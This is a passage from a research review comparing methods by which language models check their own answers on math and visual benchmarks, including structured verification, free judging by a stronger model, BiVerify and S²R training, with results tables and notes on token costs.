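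On ScienceQA and TableVQA, even the worst direct prompt beat every version with self-written questions. Adding more questions made the results worse on all three benchmarks, and with two or more, the model did worse on TableVQA than with no check. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions carry over the model's original uncertainty and draw its attention away from what the user asked. The extra questions also used more tokens, so matching token use would have widened the gap.

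On the photographs, however, one self-written question beat two of the five direct prompts. The direct prompts differed by five points there, and none was best on every benchmark. A paper that compared its scheme with only the worst direct prompt could have reported a gain of 4.5 points. The experiment covers one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

The paper also adapted the method of Weng and colleagues to images. The adapted method scored 47.68%, 81.76% and 55.12% on the three benchmarks, and one of the direct prompts did better on all three. This comparison is less certain because the figures come from different experiments in the paper.

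Zhu and colleagues then train the model to average its verdicts from all five direct prompts, and report large gains. It is hard to tell how much of these gains comes from the checking, because their control, trained only to answer, has the same scores as the untrained model to the second decimal place, for all three models on all five benchmarks. Either that training had no effect or the table is wrong.

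### Does structure help a stronger checker?

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether the gains from gpt-oss-120b came from their structured prompt, which makes the checker quote the problem and confirm each solution's assumptions. In a control, gpt-oss-120b was given the same candidates, with vote counts still hidden, but reasoned freely and named the best one or rejected them all. Both methods called gpt-oss-120b once, and only when the solver's four samples disagreed.

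JEEBench, in the last column, contains difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. All three test sets contain both original problems and altered versions.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks itself, structured | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Solver names its most consistent sample | 89.3% | 56.8% | 22.0% |
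| gpt-oss-120b checks, structured | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b judges freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |

Free judging scored higher than the structured check on every benchmark, by up to 9.2 points. It also added fewer tokens to those used for sampling: 21%, 49% and 69%, compared with 44%, 83% and 100% for the structured check.

The structured check lost because it was too strict. It never accepted more than 5.2% of wrong candidates, but the share of right ones it accepted fell from 86.7% on GSM8K to 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench. When it accepted nothing, the system kept the majority answer, which was often wrong. When it settled on one candidate, free judging agreed in all but two of 231 cases on GSM8K and in all 187 on MATH-500.

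Relaxing the rule that turned the checks into a decision made no difference, because the model almost never called a solution sound after finding a fault in it. Longer solutions didn't explain the strictness either, and Agrawal and colleagues don't identify a cause. Strictness helped slightly on MATH-500, where the structured check overturned one correct majority answer, compared with five for free judging.

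This is good evidence against one elaborate format, but it comes from a strong model checking weaker ones. Agrawal and colleagues didn't let the small solvers judge their own samples freely. The closest comparison is in the table's third row, where the solver picks the sample most consistent with the others. This simple prompt beat the structured self-check by 4.2 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH-500, though it also let the model see which answers were repeated. It didn't significantly beat the vote on any benchmark.

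The experiment doesn't include a vote over eight samples, so it isn't fully matched for compute either. The fourth sample added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so four more probably wouldn't have matched the gains from gpt-oss-120b on GSM8K and MATH-500.

### One result in favour of building checks

In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found a modest advantage for structured verification at nearly equal compute. Qwen3-4B answered 2,000 problems from the MATH training set and got 78.85% right. It then took a second look in one of three ways: continuing from its solution, looking for the earliest error and recomputing from there, or building at least two checks of its own. The prompt for the last method suggested substituting the answer back, rebuilding the equations, checking units or solving by another route.

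| Second step | Final accuracy | Right answers made wrong | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and revise | 89.75% | 2.35% | 2,320 |
| Find the first error and repair it | 89.80% | 1.45% | 2,612 |
| Build and run checks | 91.35% | 1.20% | 2,490 |

The second column of percentages shows shares of all problems. Building checks corrected more wrong answers than plain criticism and changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, for a net lead of 31 problems out of 2,000, while using 5% fewer tokens. It also adds little overhead, since the model chooses the checks and runs them all in one response.

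Most of the improvement over the first answer probably comes from the second step giving the model room to finish, rather than from finding mistakes. The first attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, and the model ran out on 45.4% of problems in the MATH-500 test set. Always building checks raised accuracy on that set from 59.0% to 75.5%, using 8,125 tokens per problem in total. Doubling the limit for the first attempt instead raised accuracy to 76.0% with 5,124 tokens.

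On GSM8K, where few solutions hit the token limit, building checks left accuracy unchanged at 93.4%. Among finished solutions, it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, while a vote among five answers raised it to 78.4%. Dip and colleagues therefore advise developers to set the first step's token limit properly before adding a second step. They did not report how plain criticism performed on finished solutions alone, which would show whether the checks find real errors better than plain criticism does.

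### Combining forward and backward checks

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, report much larger gains from a more elaborate system. It first works backward, testing the answer against the problem's conditions, for example by substituting it into an equation. It then works forward through the key claims in the solution and checks that the solution answers the whole question. If either check fails, the system revises the solution or, if the check itself was inadequate, the plan for checking. The system accepts an answer only if the same version passes both checks, so any revision cancels an earlier pass.

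Forward and backward checks should catch different mistakes. For example, if the task is to find every solution of x² = 9 and the answer given is 3, substituting 3 back into the equation succeeds even though −3 is missing. Only the forward check tests whether the list is complete.

Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 competition problems, using seven settings of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models. It scored an average of 13.5 points higher than the strongest published method they tested, and 31.2 points higher in one GPT setting. The comparison included direct checking, in the form of plain reflection prompts and a checklist method.

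The experiment doesn't show that structure caused the gain. BiVerify can call software for algebra and logical constraints, which gives exact results that the model can't produce reliably. All the iterative methods had the same limit on rounds, but one BiVerify round can include separate calls to plan a check, run the tools and reach a verdict. The sampling baseline drew only three solutions. BiVerify also beat its forward-only and backward-only versions, which is better evidence that the two directions complement each other. However, these versions were matched on the limit on rounds and may have used different numbers of tokens.

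### What changes when models train to check?

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of check before training models to check themselves. In the first, the model solves the problem again and compares answers. In the second, it confirms or rejects the answer without re-solving the problem, so that it approaches the solution from a new angle. Models often re-solved the problem even when told not to, and the researchers had to filter out those responses.

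The table shows the results for first answers to MATH-500 problems, with balanced accuracy worked out from the other two columns.

| Model and kind of check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, re-solving | 87.3% | 33.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, another method | 77.3% | 21.8% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, re-solving | 90.2% | 32.6% | 78.8% |
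| Qwen2 7B, another method | 76.2% | 30.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, re-solving | 91.2% | 43.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, another method | 82.8% | 32.0% | 75.4% |

Using another method caught more wrong answers with all three models but also rejected many more right ones. Balanced accuracy hardly improved for two models and fell by 5.7 points for Qwen2. Switching methods therefore seems to make a model less likely to repeat a mistake, but the model is also worse at the new method, as with backward questions. *SVSR* (2026) reports the same trade-off in models that work with images, where proof by contradiction gave more balanced verdicts than direct derivation but was less accurate overall.

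Ma and colleagues trained a model to do the alternative kind of check. They built examples in which the model makes as many as three wrong attempts, recognizes each one as wrong, and then solves the problem. The wrong attempts came from the model itself, so it learned to recognize its own errors. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reaching a right answer or, in another version, for each correct attempt and each correct judgment of an attempt.

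Training on 3,111 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.4%. The initial score was low because the model had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 83.2%. Training on the same number of long solutions from a stronger model gave 80.2%, which was 1.4 points, or seven problems, below training the model to check its work. Across seven benchmarks, the difference was 0.9 points.

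These results show that a small model can learn to check itself with modest compute. Ma and colleagues didn't train a version that checks by re-solving the problem, so the results don't establish whether the kind of check matters for the final answer.

### How often do reasoning models check without being asked?

Reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a separate scheme has to find mistakes those checks missed. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the built-in checks contribute. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a model reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

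More than 90% of reflections kept the previous answer, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection might help.

Most first answers to easy problems are right, and a good check should confirm them, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a failure in itself. It's more useful to compare the tokens the checks use with the accuracy they add. When Kang and colleagues stopped the models early, once they had produced a few plausible answers, token use fell by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%. So the checks help, but they use many tokens for a small gain in accuracy.

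In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied checks of intermediate results as well as final answers. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in solutions by four reasoning models. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40–58% of reflective steps checked an earlier result, and the rest mostly reconsidered the approach. About 85–95% of the checks found nothing wrong, depending on the benchmark.

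Many of those checks were avoidable. Long and colleagues recorded whether past checks had found errors, and told the model to move on when similar checks had rarely been useful. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

Neither study counts how often models substitute an answer back into the problem. Long and colleagues group this check with repeated arithmetic and other constraint checks. We know that current models often check their answers and rarely change them, but not whether substitution finds more errors than repeating the calculation. A useful measurement would count, for each kind of check, how many wrong answers models applied it to and how many of those they then corrected.

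Some evidence suggests that repetition is the problem. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's immediate answers with its answers after full reasoning and found that reasoning often led back to the same wrong answer. In those cases, the extra tokens make the error look better supported without testing it independently.

Checks may help more during training than after an answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that contained between one and six successive answers, using the same total number of training tokens each time. The models that saw six were 4.05 points more accurate than those that saw one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right and only 0.3 from later corrections. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* also supports this, since models trained only to judge their own solutions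 solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better.
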